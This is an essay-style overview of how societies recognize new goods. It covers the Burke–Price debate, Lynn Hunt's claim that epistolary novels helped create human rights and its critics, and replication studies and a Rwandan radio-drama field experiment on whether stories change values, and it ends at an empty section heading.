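# How societies came to recognize new goods: movements, novels, experiments in living and legal argument

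## What does it mean for a society to recognize a new good?

A good is something worth having, doing or being, for its own sake or as part of a good life. Societies change their minds about goods. Control over one's own labour, freedom from sexual pressure at work and a disabled person's say over daily life now have support in law and custom across much of the world, where people once had no words for them or denied that they mattered. Philosophers, historians and political scientists study how such changes happen, mostly under the headings of moral progress, rights and social norms. A famous dispute over whether there can be anything new in morality took place in England in 1789 and 1790.

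### Price and Burke

On 4 November 1789 Richard Price, a Dissenting minister (a Protestant outside the Church of England), preached in London to a society that commemorated the Revolution of 1688, when James II lost the throne to William III. The French National Assembly had adopted its Declaration of the Rights of Man and Citizen ten weeks earlier. In the sermon, *A Discourse on the Love of Our Country* (1789), Price gave thanks for having lived to see "the rights of men better understood than ever". He believed the revolutions of his day had come about because Milton and Locke in England, and Montesquieu and Turgot in France, had spread sound ideas of government.

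Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who like Price had supported the American Revolution, published his reply, *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, on 1 November 1790. It drew many pamphlets and books in response, and Canavan (1999), in *Burke and the French Revolution I*, singles out those by Thomas Paine and James Mackintosh. Burke wrote that the English had made no discoveries in morality and thought that "no discoveries are to be made". He also expected few in the principles of government or in ideas of liberty, which people had understood long before. He thought each person's private stock of reason was small, so individuals do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He therefore defended prejudice, by which he meant settled opinion that people hold without working out the grounds for themselves. He thought it usually contains some wisdom, and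 that a person can act on it in an emergency, when there is no time to reason.

The two men were closer on one point than the exchange suggests, because Price did not think that the rights of men were new. He spoke of their "recovery", told the oppressors of the world to restore them, and complained of people who called reformation innovation. He thought the change was that more people now understood these rights, and that much remained to be done. The toleration that followed 1688 covered only those who could accept the doctrinal articles of the Church of England, and the test laws still kept Dissenters out of public office. Even the French Declaration, which he printed as an appendix, left him dissatisfied. Its article on religious opinion protected a speaker only as long as he did not disturb the public order established by law. Price pointed out that those terms would let Spain go on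 punishing anyone who wrote against the Inquisition.

An idea can be old, then, and still lack general acceptance and legal protection. Recognition here means the process by which a good that was unnamed or denied becomes widely accepted and protected by custom or law. A good is "new" if it has recently gone through that process or is still going through it. In *Inventing Human Rights*, a history of the eighteenth-century declarations, Hunt (2007) asks why anyone had to assert equal rights if they are self-evident, and why people did so only at certain times and places. In the English Bill of Rights of 1689, Parliament appealed to the ancient liberties of the English, whereas by 1776 Jefferson was writing of the rights of all men. Even so, the men who made the declarations left out slaves, free blacks, people without property and, everywhere, women.

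Jefferson's generation may have discovered a good that already existed, or they may have created one. Moral realists, who hold that some moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, favour the language of discovery. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, cites Michael Huemer's argument that the truth of liberal values best explains why societies have moved towards them. Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, rejects this inference because he thinks cultures have agreed on basic values all along, which leaves no growing agreement for moral facts to explain. His view is close to Burke's, although Sauer is an anti-realist. A historian can leave the matter open, since the record of who named a good, who demanded it and when the law changed is the same on either view. Saying that a society recognized a good also does not imply approval, because a society can come to cherish something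 that is no good at all. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging such changes by the process that produced them.

### Goods, beneficiaries and rules

Philosophers usually explain the phrase "for its own sake" with a chain of questions. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives an example in which someone asks why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it meets their needs, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Sooner or later the answer to "why is that good?" is "it just is". Whatever gets that answer is good in its own right, while everything earlier in the chain is good for what it leads to. Many of the goods that people have fought for are good in both ways. Someone who wants to decide when to get up and whom to see may value making those decisions as well as the life that doing so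 makes possible.

In 1973 the philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the longest lists of things good in themselves. It includes life, health, knowledge, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation, and almost any philosopher who has written on the question could find a favourite answer on it. At that level of description Burke looks right, since nobody discovered freedom in 1789. But the list omits the value that a growing number of people now find in wilderness or animal species, apart from any use to human beings. Frankena might have replied that "beauty" or "knowledge" already covered it. How many new goods there are depends on how specifically we describe them, and laws and customs use specific descriptions. For example, general agreement that freedom is good does little to help a woman whose employer presses her for sex.

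A society that comes to value wilderness has accepted a new good. Writers on moral change often confuse this with two other kinds of change. One is the extension of an old good to more people, as when women gained the vote that men already had. Peter Singer's phrase "the expanding circle" has made this the best-known picture of moral progress. The other is the adoption or abandonment of a rule of conduct. For example, the first Geneva Convention required armies to treat captured medical staff as neutrals rather than as spoils of war. Its campaigners persuaded commanders to accept a rule that served a good they already recognized, the saving of wounded soldiers' lives.

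Philosophers' typologies of moral progress make finer divisions. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), include better moral concepts and a better understanding of the virtues among the types of progress. Sauer, who thinks his colleagues dwell too much on the expanding circle, adds gains in well-being and liberty, better norms and better compliance with them. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, separates "narrow" progress, which is a change in people's moral attitudes, from "wide" progress, which also includes better conditions such as a fall in child mortality. Parents could welcome a vaccine without revising their values, but recognizing a new good requires a change in attitudes, so it is progress in the narrow sense.

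Actual cases mix the kinds. Women's suffrage was partly an extension, but most women did not at first share the suffragists' view of their political interests. The suffragists had to persuade them that the vote was worth having before the campaign could succeed.

### Four stages

A society typically recognizes a new good in four stages. First, someone puts the good into words. Second, a minority lives by it or demands it. Third, opinion shifts in the wider population. Finally, institutions protect it, through courts and statutes or through the ordinary rules of workplaces, churches and schools.

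The closest model in political science, from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describes the life cycle of a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, among states. It begins with "norm entrepreneurs", who call attention to an issue, or even create one, through the language they use to name and dramatize it. They always face rival norms and often have to behave badly by existing standards, as suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences, broke windows and refused to pay taxes. If they win over a critical mass of states, which rarely happens before about a third have adopted the norm, the rest follow quickly in a "cascade" because they feel pressure to conform and want standing among other states. The cycle ends when people stop arguing about the norm, as most have about whether women should vote.

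Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. The campaign took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930 to persuade twenty countries, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. But Finnemore and Sikkink stress that norms don't always complete the pattern, and many never reach the tipping point.

The stages also don't have to come in order. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. After 1930 some governments did so with no domestic pressure, so the law came before the local demand. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), note that behaviour can change without a prior change in rules, and that people sometimes drift into a new way of doing things through incompetence at the old one. A society can also go backwards. The French deputies wrote the rights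 of man into a founding document in 1789, and within a few years the government of the Terror was violating them.

### Four mechanisms

A mechanism is a repeatable process by which a good gains recognition. Four have attracted most of the debate: novels, social movements, experiments in living and legal argument. Readers of a story follow someone else's life closely, and may come to see what had looked like the natural order of things as a loss. Hunt argues that eighteenth-century novels contributed to the rise of human rights in this way. Social movements work by contention, which means making demands on others in ways that disrupt habit, from petitions and boycotts to strikes and revolt. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams regards them as sources of moral inquiry as well as political action.

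"Experiments in living" is John Stuart Mill's phrase for living by a different idea of the good so that people can judge the results. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, applies it to the labour systems that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery, where freed people's demands helped shape what freedom meant. In legal argument, someone turns a complaint into a claim that a court or legislature has to answer. If the claim succeeds, the law defines the good and provides a remedy for people who are denied it. Burke called jurisprudence "the collected reason of ages", which lawyers had built up by applying principles of justice to an endless variety of human concerns.

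These processes overlap. Elizabeth Anderson's lecture on abolition, which the University of Bath summarizes in *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, looks at movements that change norms by setting up new ways of living, so they are experiments in living as well as campaigns. Other explanations of moral change don't depend on novels or court cases. Sauer's list of drivers, for example, includes larger social groups, new technology and greater supplies of energy.

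### How to tell whether a mechanism caused a change

Price was sure that writers had brought about the revolutions of his time. What would it take to show that he was right?

At a minimum, the supposed cause has to come before the change, and preferably not a hundred years before it. Locke does poorly on this test, and Rousseau does better, at least on vocabulary. He used the phrase "rights of man" in *The Social Contract* in 1762, and Hunt quotes an underground newsletter of June 1763 whose author already treated it as in common use. But the close timing doesn't prove that Rousseau caused the change. He may have put into words what his readers were beginning to think anyway, or something else may have influenced both him and them.

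A second kind of evidence is exposure. If books changed minds, people who read them should have changed more than people who did not, and heavy readers more than light ones. But readers choose their books. A Frenchman who bought Rousseau in 1762 probably already leaned toward Rousseau's views, so a researcher needs to know what he thought beforehand, or find people who read the book for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

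Researchers can also compare places that had the mechanism with places that lacked it, and work on suffrage does this unusually well. Between 1890 and 1930, the Western countries with strong national women's movements were the most likely to grant the vote, which supports the suffragists' own account of their success. Latin American governments set up an official regional body for women's issues in 1928, but the vote spread there in much the same way as in regions without one. That counts against official international bodies as the main cause. Still, countries with strong movements may also have been richer or better schooled, and how far we can trust a comparison depends on how well it allows for such differences. Comparison also gets harder as a norm spreads, because governments copy one another. Someone who looked only at the years after 1930 might wrongly conclude that domestic movements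 had never mattered.

An experiment avoids the problem that people choose what they read. The researcher randomly assigns people to read either a story or something else, then compares their views. Any systematic difference must come from the reading. Occasionally an accident divides people in the same way, as when a broadcaster's signal reaches one valley but not the next. Experiments are limited in scale, however, because a psychologist can assign a novel for a fortnight but not a suffrage movement to half the world's countries for eighty years.

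Historians rarely have all four kinds of evidence for the same change. Regular opinion polls date only from the 1930s, so for most earlier changes no one measured what ordinary people thought before and after. As Sauer points out, the surviving documents come disproportionately from the wealthy, which is a particular problem when the good is one that the poor wanted and the rich withheld. The mechanisms also tend to occur together. A country with a lively press is likely to have had novels, petitions and lawsuits in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

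Most scholars of norms fall back on process tracing, which means following a change step by step through the documents. Sometimes there are few steps to follow. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted the treaty that became the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink call the neutrality of medical staff clearly traceable to his efforts, and the claim is hard to dispute. But it doesn't tell us whether someone else would have done the same ten years later. The historian Christopher Brown discussed that kind of question about abolition in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. Signs of antislavery feeling go back before the seventeenth century, yet abolitionism became a mainstream view in Britain only in the eighteenth. Historians can't rerun the period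 to see whether that was likely or a fluke.

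## Did the eighteenth-century novel help create human rights?

Rousseau published *Julie, or the New Heloise*, a best-selling love story told through its characters' letters, in 1761, a year before he wrote of the "rights of man" in *The Social Contract*. Hunt argues that the love story mattered for human rights too, because epistolary novels like it led readers to feel that servants and young women had inner lives like their own, which made it possible to believe in equal rights. The historian Gordon Wood called her book a tour de force of compression in a New York Times review, whose opening appears in Legal History Blog's *Wood reviews Hunt, Inventing Human Rights* (2007), but other reviewers doubted the book's central claim.

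Men of property already claimed autonomy, the freedom to run their own lives. If Hunt is right, novel readers came to think that it mattered to a maidservant as well, so they mainly extended an old good to more people. Her parallel argument about torture concerns something closer to a new good, the inviolability of the body.

### Why equality came to seem obvious

Jefferson first called the truths in the Declaration of Independence "sacred & undeniable", then changed this to "self-evident". The new wording spared him from defending them since, as Hunt points out, an assertion that needs an argument isn't self-evident. Neither the drafting committee nor Congress asked him for an argument. Yet Jefferson owned slaves, at a time when most people took it for granted that some were born to serve others. Hunt asks how equality could have seemed obvious to such a man.

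Hunt looks for the answer in feelings. Denis Diderot, co-editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, wrote in 1755 that almost everyone was convinced of natural right by an "interior feeling", whether or not they had ever thought about it. Hunt thinks this feeling had two parts. People had to see each person as a separate individual, capable of making moral judgements. They also had to recognize that other people were the same inside, which takes empathy.

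Hunt thinks people in the eighteenth century extended empathy further than before. They did not invent it, since the capacity for it has a biological basis. People had always felt for their relatives, fellow parishioners and social equals, but not readily for servants. Voltaire's secretary told a story about a Madame Duchâtelet, who undressed in front of her menservants because she did not consider it proven that valets were men. Christians had also long accepted that souls were equal in heaven without concluding that people should have equal rights on earth.

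Hunt argues that novels gave readers practice in crossing these lines. In her account, reading changed people's brains, and the changes "came back out as new concepts" about how to organize society. Many people had to go through this at about the same time, and together they created a social setting in which a declaration of equal rights could be convincing.

### A scene from *Pamela*

Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) is told in the letters of a young servant. Early in the book she tells her mother about an encounter with her employer, Mr. B, in the summer-house. He kisses her two or three times, and when she breaks away and makes for the door, he holds her back and shuts it. He tells her not to be afraid, and she says she won't stay. He calls her a hussy and asks whether she knows whom she is speaking to. She replies that she does, and that she may well forget she is his servant "when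 you forget what belongs to a Master". When he asks whether he has done her any harm, she says he has done her the greatest harm in the world by teaching her to forget herself and lessening the distance that fortune put between them.

No narrator introduces the scene or tells the reader what to think of it. Richardson doesn't use quotation marks, so Mr. B's words appear inside Pamela's sentences. The reader sees the letter as her mother would, while seeing the room through Pamela's eyes. At the start she would have given her life for a farthing. Then Mr. B asks his question about rank, and she writes that she "lost all Fear, and all Respect". In a theatre the audience would have to infer that change from the actress's voice and face. Hunt adds that a play can't dwell on a character's thoughts for long, whereas Pamela later writes for pages about whether to kill herself.

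Letters also keep the reader in suspense, because the letter-writer doesn't yet know what will happen. Ritchie Robertson, in an extract on Literary Hub from his history of the Enlightenment, contrasts letters with the older kind of first-person story, in which someone looks back late in life on events that memory has already put in order.

Pamela argues from rank when she complains that Mr. B has stepped out of his place and pulled her out of hers. She never says that she is his equal, and she has no general term for what he is doing, such as "sexual harassment." But Hunt argues that readers, after spending hundreds of pages with a servant's thoughts, find her the equal of her master or better.

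### What readers wrote

The heroines of Hunt's other two examples come to sadder ends. In Richardson's *Clarissa* (1747–48), a young woman runs away to avoid a marriage her family wants to force on her. Lovelace, the man who helps her escape, later drugs and rapes her. He offers to marry her, but she refuses and dies. Rousseau's Julie gives up her penniless tutor to marry the older man her father has chosen, and dies after saving her son from drowning.

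Readers responded intensely. One told Rousseau that he had not wept at Julie's death but had been "shrieking, howling like an animal". Louis François, a retired army officer, wrote that he had never shed such delicious tears and would gladly have died at that moment. Charles-Joseph Panckoucke, later a well-known publisher, had felt "the purity of Julie's emotions" pass through his heart. Hunt finds it significant that these men identified with Julie, even though the novel offered them a male lover to identify with.

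Diderot described the experience of reading Richardson in his eulogy of the novelist, who died in 1761. He had caught himself calling out warnings to the characters, like a child at the theatre for the first time. In a few hours he had been through more situations than a long life could offer, and when the book ended he felt alone. He thought such reading drew people towards the good and made them disgusted by injustice, though they could not say why.

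Opponents of novels thought them just as powerful. In 1755 the abbé Armand-Pierre Jacquin wrote a 400-page book arguing that they destroyed marriage and parental authority, and moralists worried that novels made servants discontented. Jefferson agreed with Diderot. When a relative asked him for a list of books in 1771, he included Richardson and Rousseau and argued that fiction gives us a strong desire to act charitably.

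The market for such books was growing quickly. Publishers brought out 115 French editions of *Julie* between 1761 and 1800, and ten in English. Eight new French novels appeared in 1701, 52 in 1750 and 112 in 1789. In Britain the number rose from about 30 a year in the 1770s to 70 in the 1790s. These counts of titles and editions don't measure how many people read the books. The figure for *Julie* also covers eleven years after the French Declaration, and editions from those years can't have helped to bring it about.

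### Torture and the body

In 1762 a court in Toulouse convicted Jean Calas, a sixty-four-year-old Protestant, of murdering his son to stop him from becoming a Catholic. Before the execution, torturers stretched Calas with cranks and pulleys and forced water down his throat to make him name accomplices. The executioner then broke his bones with an iron rod. Calas said to the end that he was innocent. Voltaire made the case famous across Europe, but at first he objected only to the judges' religious bigotry. He did not condemn judicial torture until 1766.

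Voltaire took four years to notice a cruelty that now seems obvious. Hunt thinks people had to change their view of the body before they could feel for a convict. Under the older view, a criminal's pain served the community by making up for the crime and frightening onlookers into obedience, and many people believed that a body in pain would reveal the truth. Even Calas's defenders argued on these terms, saying that his firmness under torture proved him innocent. By the 1780s, many educated people thought that pain belonged to the sufferer alone and that the state should not use it for other ends.

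Hunt connects this with changes in everyday habits. People had begun to use handkerchiefs, sleep in separate bedrooms, listen to opera in silence and order portraits of themselves, all of which encouraged them to see each body as separate and private. She admits that it may seem "rather a stretch" to link blowing one's nose to the abolition of torture.

The views of the jurist Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans are a problem for any theory that rests on empathy alone. In 1767 he defended torture and harsh punishment against Cesare Beccaria, the young Italian whose *Essay on Crimes and Punishments* (1764) had become the reformers' main text. Muyart agreed that spectators identify with a man on the scaffold, and he favoured the cruellest punishments for that reason, since they would frighten the crowd most. He and Beccaria disagreed about how a government may use people's fellow feeling.

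The best evidence of a link between novels and law comes from 1786, when Charles-Marguerite Dupaty, a magistrate, published a 251-page brief on behalf of three men sentenced to be broken on the wheel for aggravated theft. He wrote parts of it in the prisoners' voices. One says that half his body was swollen for six months, another that he nearly lost a leg because of his irons, and the scene ends with Dupaty in tears. The Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, had the brief burned, and its spokesman complained that it read like a novel. The crown had already ended torture to obtain confessions in 1780, and in 1788 it provisionally abolished the torture of condemned prisoners. The revolutionary government abolished what remained of judicial torture in 1789.

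Torture also ended in places where public feeling can't have had much to do with it. Frederick the Great abolished it in Prussia in 1754, ten years before Beccaria's book. Hunt mentions in her notes that some scholars doubt whether Enlightenment writers had any part in its decline. One of them, the legal historian John Langbein, puts more weight on the rules of evidence, arguing that judges had less need to extract a confession once they could punish a suspect without one.

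### Timing, place and readership

Hunt asks whether it can be a coincidence that the three great novels of identification came out just before people began to speak of the rights of man. Something else could have led to both. The historian David A. Bell, in the London Review of Books, points to similar changes in other arts during the same decades. Actors stopped playing to the audience and behaved as if an invisible wall stood at the front of the stage. Painters showed people absorbed in what they were doing, unaware that anyone was looking. Readers also identified with the heroes of ancient history. As a boy, Rousseau read Plutarch's lives of famous Greeks and Romans and felt that he became the person he was reading about.

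Bell suspects that a decline in religious belief explains much of this. Educated Europeans had seen human beings as wretched sinners who could hope only for God's grace, a view that gave no obvious reason to think people had rights. If he is right, the novels may have been as much a result of the change as a cause of it.

Comparing countries also gives Hunt's argument little support, as evidence in her own book shows. Richardson was English, and the English read him first. Yet in 1752 Parliament made the punishment for murder more gruesome by ordering surgeons to dissect murderers' bodies, and by some estimates the number of capital offences tripled over the century. In 1753, five years after the last volumes of *Clarissa*, Parliament made it illegal for anyone under twenty-one to marry without the consent of a father or guardian. It granted only 325 divorces between 1700 and 1857. French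 couples obtained about 20,000 between 1792 and 1803, after the revolutionaries legalized divorce. Readers in both countries had wept over Clarissa, but family law changed faster in France, which had a revolution.

Peasants made up as much as 80 per cent of the French population, and Hunt acknowledges that they seldom read novels, when they could read at all. Bell found a 1790 speech to National Guardsmen in Toulouse, who probably did not speak standard French. The speaker told them in the local dialect that absolutely everyone had an equal right to justice. Men like these kept the Revolution alive, while many leaders of the counter-revolution had certainly read novels. Bell suggests that ordinary people could have learned about equality from other experiences, such as seeing a blatant injustice, joining a crowd or putting on a guardsman's uniform.

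Hunt has a partial answer. Servants in the big cities read novels, and even some people who couldn't read knew who Clarissa and Julie were. In any case, the men who drafted the declarations belonged to the reading classes. This limits her claim to a small but important group. Novels may help explain why Jefferson and the French deputies found equality convincing, but other causes must explain why guardsmen in Toulouse did.

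### Where sympathy stopped

Many people who wept for Pamela tolerated slavery, and the men who identified with Julie did not give women the vote. Reviewing Hunt for *Ethics & International Affairs* in 2008, Bronwyn Leebaw recalls that the writer Olympe de Gouges demanded equal rights for Frenchwomen, was vilified by her opponents, and died on the guillotine.

Hunt accepts these facts and offers two explanations. People believed that autonomy required independence, and they thought that women naturally depended on fathers or husbands. They could therefore admire a woman's struggle to govern herself as a private virtue without giving her political rights. Hunt also thinks that the declarations had a momentum of their own. Once the French deputies had given rights to Protestants, they had to consider Jews, and then free black men and slaves. Leebaw objects that Hunt writes about rights as if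 they could act by themselves. She also notices that Hunt has shifted, without saying so, from the empathy of the privileged to the outrage of the people they excluded. If excluded people had to press for their own rights, empathy had not been enough. The antislavery campaign would show the limits of empathy on a much larger scale.

The plots raise a related difficulty. Julie obeys her father, and Pamela marries the man who tried to seduce her. A reader could have finished either book convinced that a good woman submits. Hunt asks whether Rousseau meant to celebrate Julie's sacrifice or to present it as a tragedy. She answers that readers admired the heroines' strength of will, and felt the constraints on them all the more because the heroines could not escape. The letters to Rousseau fit this answer, but they also fit the view that readers learned to admire submission, since his correspondents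 praised Julie's virtue as warmly as they mourned her.

Reading does not always direct sympathy towards the weak, either. In *Clarissa*, Lovelace writes letters too, so readers see into his mind as well as Clarissa's. In *Watching the Opera in Silence*, a 2008 review essay, Delgado agrees with Hunt that reading builds empathy, but argues that early American fiction built it for settlers, Indian fighters and plantation owners. He thinks this helps explain why rights later advanced less far in the United States than in Europe. Hunt concedes something similar about Europe. By the 1790s Gothic novelists were offering scenes of rape and torture for thrills, and the marquis de Sade turned the long seduction plots of books like *Clarissa* into pornography.

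Samuel Moyn, a historian who reviewed the book for The Nation, adds that strong pity can make people cruel, citing Hannah Arendt's view that compassion for the suffering poor helped to produce the Terror. Petitioners from the Paris Commune urged the National Convention to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity. All this suggests that feeling other people's pain does little to determine how people act until they decide whose pain counts and how to respond to it.

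### The rights of man and human rights

Moyn also argues in The Nation that Hunt's starting point, sympathy for suffering, might explain a ban on torture but not the rights to own property, publish freely or practise one's religion, which were central to the declarations. Those rights came from a different tradition, which ran from the Stoics through Christian natural law to the social-contract theorists of the seventeenth century. He thinks humanitarian feeling broadened that tradition but did not determine it.

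Moyn then separates the rights of man from today's human rights. In 1789 the French declared the rights of man "and citizen", and expected the nation to protect them. *A Law Unto Itself*, Sieff's review of Moyn's book *The Last Utopia*, describes this as a politics of citizenship at home. Human rights campaigners today focus on suffering abroad, and usually regard states as the problem. Moyn finds no international movement of this kind in the century after the Revolution. Diplomats and lawyers used the phrase "human rights" from the 1940s, but it entered common speech only in the 1970s, when dissidents in Eastern Europe took it up. He compares tracing human rights back to 1789 to crediting Thomas Edison with the Internet.

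Some of Moyn's colleagues think he divides history too sharply. The Immanent Frame's *Not Church history?* (2015) accuses him of treating ideas as if they had no precursors. LPE Project's *When Splitters Become Lumpers* describes how *The Last Utopia* disconnected human rights from abolition, decolonization and even the Universal Declaration of 1948. Bell thinks Moyn makes a good case for a second great change in the twentieth century, but that Hunt's question of how equal rights came to seem obvious still stands. Bell suggests that *How These Truths Became Self-Evident* would have been a better title for her book.

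The strength of Hunt's case therefore depends on which event she is explaining. The timing is good for the declarations of 1776 and 1789, because the men who wrote them had grown up with these novels. It is very poor for the mass movement of the 1970s. People kept reading novels between 1794 and 1948, but Hunt herself said in a Harvard lecture that interest in the rights of man was in eclipse during those years (*The literary roots of human rights*, Harvard Gazette, 2008).

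### What the historical record can show

The documents support the first part of Hunt's argument well. Many educated readers, including men, felt intensely for heroines of another sex or a lower rank, and they said so at the time. Dupaty's brief is good evidence that lawyers could use the novelists' methods for political ends and that judges feared the results.

The evidence that these feelings changed readers' beliefs is much weaker. In the letters Hunt quotes, readers write about tears, virtue and the characters, but never about law or government. Perhaps the effect was unconscious, as Diderot thought, but then we should not expect to find it in letters. The people who wrote to Rousseau were also probably the ones his book moved most. Nobody recorded what they thought about equality before they read it, or what similar people who never read it thought.

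Hunt says that there is "no easy or obvious way to prove or even measure" the effect she describes, and that novel reading was only one of the ways people could have learned to identify with others across social lines. At Harvard she agreed that human rights had grown from several causes. This modest version of her thesis is plausible. Novels probably made equality easier to believe in for some of the people who later declared it. But we can't learn from the archives whether Jefferson would have written the same sentence if he had never read a novel, and we can run experiments only on living readers.

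## Does reading or watching stories change what people value?

Reading a novel such as *Pamela* might have several different effects, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A reader might become better at guessing what a frightened servant is thinking, feel sorry for servants, or decide that a maid has a right to be left alone and dismiss a steward who pesters one. Psychologists call the skill of working out what other people think and feel "theory of mind" or "mentalizing", and swindlers need it as much as nurses do. Fellow feeling doesn't determine people's values either, since Muyart de Vouglans counted on it to make cruel punishments more frightening.

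Most experiments on fiction don't measure changes in what people value or how they act. They usually measure mentalizing.

### Reading the mind in the eyes

The best-known experiments are by the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano, who published them in *Science* in 2013. They recruited people online and had them read a short piece of either literary or popular fiction. Characters in literary fiction are often complicated and behave unexpectedly, so Kidd and Castano thought readers would have to work harder to understand them. Participants then took tests of mentalizing, which means working out what other people think and feel. The main test shows 36 photographs of people's eyes, each with four words to choose from, such as "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful". People who had just read literary fiction did better than those who had read popular fiction.

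Other researchers had trouble getting the same result. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero, Weisberg and colleagues, 2016) combined the work of three independent research groups, which randomly assigned 792 people to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Literary fiction gave no significant advantage over any of the alternatives. People who recognized more authors' names on a checklist, a rough measure of lifetime fiction reading, scored higher on the eyes test whatever they had just read. But people who are good at reading faces may be drawn to novels, and people with large vocabularies may do well on both measures.

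van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues, in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction* (2018), repeated part of one of the original experiments and largely confirmed it, with 393 people in the final sample. However, the result depended on whom they left out. Like Kidd and Castano, they dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an average page. A page held about 1,200 words, which takes most people four or five minutes, so many skimmers could have stayed in. When the team analysed the same data with different exclusion rules, the advantage of literary fiction disappeared. They also noticed that three of Kidd and Castano's four key results lay very close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. A real effect tends to produce some results well clear of it.

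FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists six attempts to repeat the study: four failures, one success and one mixed result. The tally is a little misleading because the success and one of the failures come from the same experiment, which Van Kuijk's team had reported as a failure in a Dutch journal in 2015, using the other exclusion rules. The mixed result comes from Kidd and Castano themselves, who got one successful replication and two uninformative ones. Even with these qualifications, there is little reason to think that reading one short story makes people noticeably better at reading faces.

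### How small the average effect is

Researchers pool experiments because single ones are often too small to detect a slight effect. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combined 70 experiments in which about 5,600 people read fiction and about 5,500 did something else. The fiction readers scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21).

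A difference of 0.14 standard deviations would be about two points on an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points. If one fiction reader and one member of the comparison group were chosen at random, the fiction reader would have the higher score about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance alone. The advantage over nonfiction readers was only 0.10, which means the fiction reader would score higher about 53 times in 100.

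Wimmer and colleagues found that fiction had a statistically significant effect on mentalizing and empathy, but not on moral thinking or judgements about other social groups, which are the outcomes closest to a change in values. Fiction may still affect those two, since the study also found no significant difference between outcomes. Wimmer and colleagues counted the eyes test as a measure of empathy, while most other researchers treat it as a test of mentalizing, so some of the apparent gain in empathy may be a gain in recognizing expressions.

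Perhaps the reading assignments were too short. Half were between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, while *Clarissa* has nearly a million. If people learn by practice, longer texts should have larger effects, but Wimmer's team found no sign of this in assignments that ranged from 273 words to about 350,000. They also pooled 114 studies of lifetime reading. People who had read more fiction did slightly better on many measures, with a correlation of 0.16. But the link was strongest for verbal ability, and such studies can't show whether the reading came first.

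Some experiments found that a story made readers less prejudiced, for example against Arab Muslims, but the researchers had usually chosen a story they expected to have this effect. The philosophers Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend argue that we can't generalize from such results to all fiction, since other stories may strengthen prejudice, and they think harm is more likely than benefit.

### Keen's doubt

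Suzanne Keen, a literary scholar, raised a different objection in *Empathy and the Novel* (2007). She accepts that readers feel strongly for characters but doubts that this leads them to help anyone. In her view, people let themselves feel so much for Clarissa partly because Clarissa is fictional and can't ask them for money, so they can drop the caution they would show towards a stranger in trouble. When they close the book there is nobody to help, and they may feel that weeping was itself a good deed.

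Keen's argument fits the letters to Rousseau, which describe their writers' tears at length and propose no reforms. It is harder to test in a laboratory, where the opportunities to help are usually trivial. Field studies test it better because they follow people for months or years and record what they do. Their audiences also hear or watch far more than one short story.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

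In 1994 extremists in Rwanda organized a genocide that killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority in three months. A radio station had prepared the way with anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary. Ten years later a nongovernmental organization, LaBenevolencija, began broadcasting a soap opera, *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), to encourage reconciliation. Censors would not have allowed direct mention of ethnicity, so the writers invented two communities that fall out over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love, start a youth coalition for peace and defy the leaders who want war.

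In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck tested *New Dawn* in twelve communities, with forty adults in each. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants played each group four twenty-minute episodes on a portable stereo.

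The scriptwriters wanted listeners to learn that mass violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that traumatized people can recover. But the two sets of listeners held much the same beliefs on these points at the end, and the *New Dawn* audience was slightly less likely to think that recovery was possible. Listeners had lived through the events and trusted their own memories over the script. One participant rejected the idea of a slow build-up, saying that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

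Listeners' sense of how people in Rwanda do or should behave did change. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences. They were also less inclined to tell their children to marry within their own group. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of giving that advice had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of *New Dawn*.

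Behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes and took notes while people decided who would look after them. In the health groups, someone usually proposed the local official and everyone agreed, while in the *New Dawn* groups people argued, and some said that the group could manage the stereo itself. The six health groups produced one dissenting opinion in total, and the six *New Dawn* groups produced seven.

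The good at stake in that discussion was open dissent, in a country where a proverb advises the weak to rest calmly and cross their arms. Seven remarks are not many, though, and nobody knows whether the habit lasted. The distinction between beliefs and norms is also not that sharp. Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a statement about norms, but a respondent could easily have thought it asked for her own opinion.

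Paluck thinks listening in a group was probably essential. The audience laughed and clapped when the lovers were reunited, and called out to the girl to hold on. Each listener learned what the characters thought and saw that the neighbours approved. If this is right, a story can help a good gain recognition without changing anyone's values, because people who already privately value it discover that others do too. A novel read alone would then work differently from a radio play heard in a crowd.

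### Small families in Brazil

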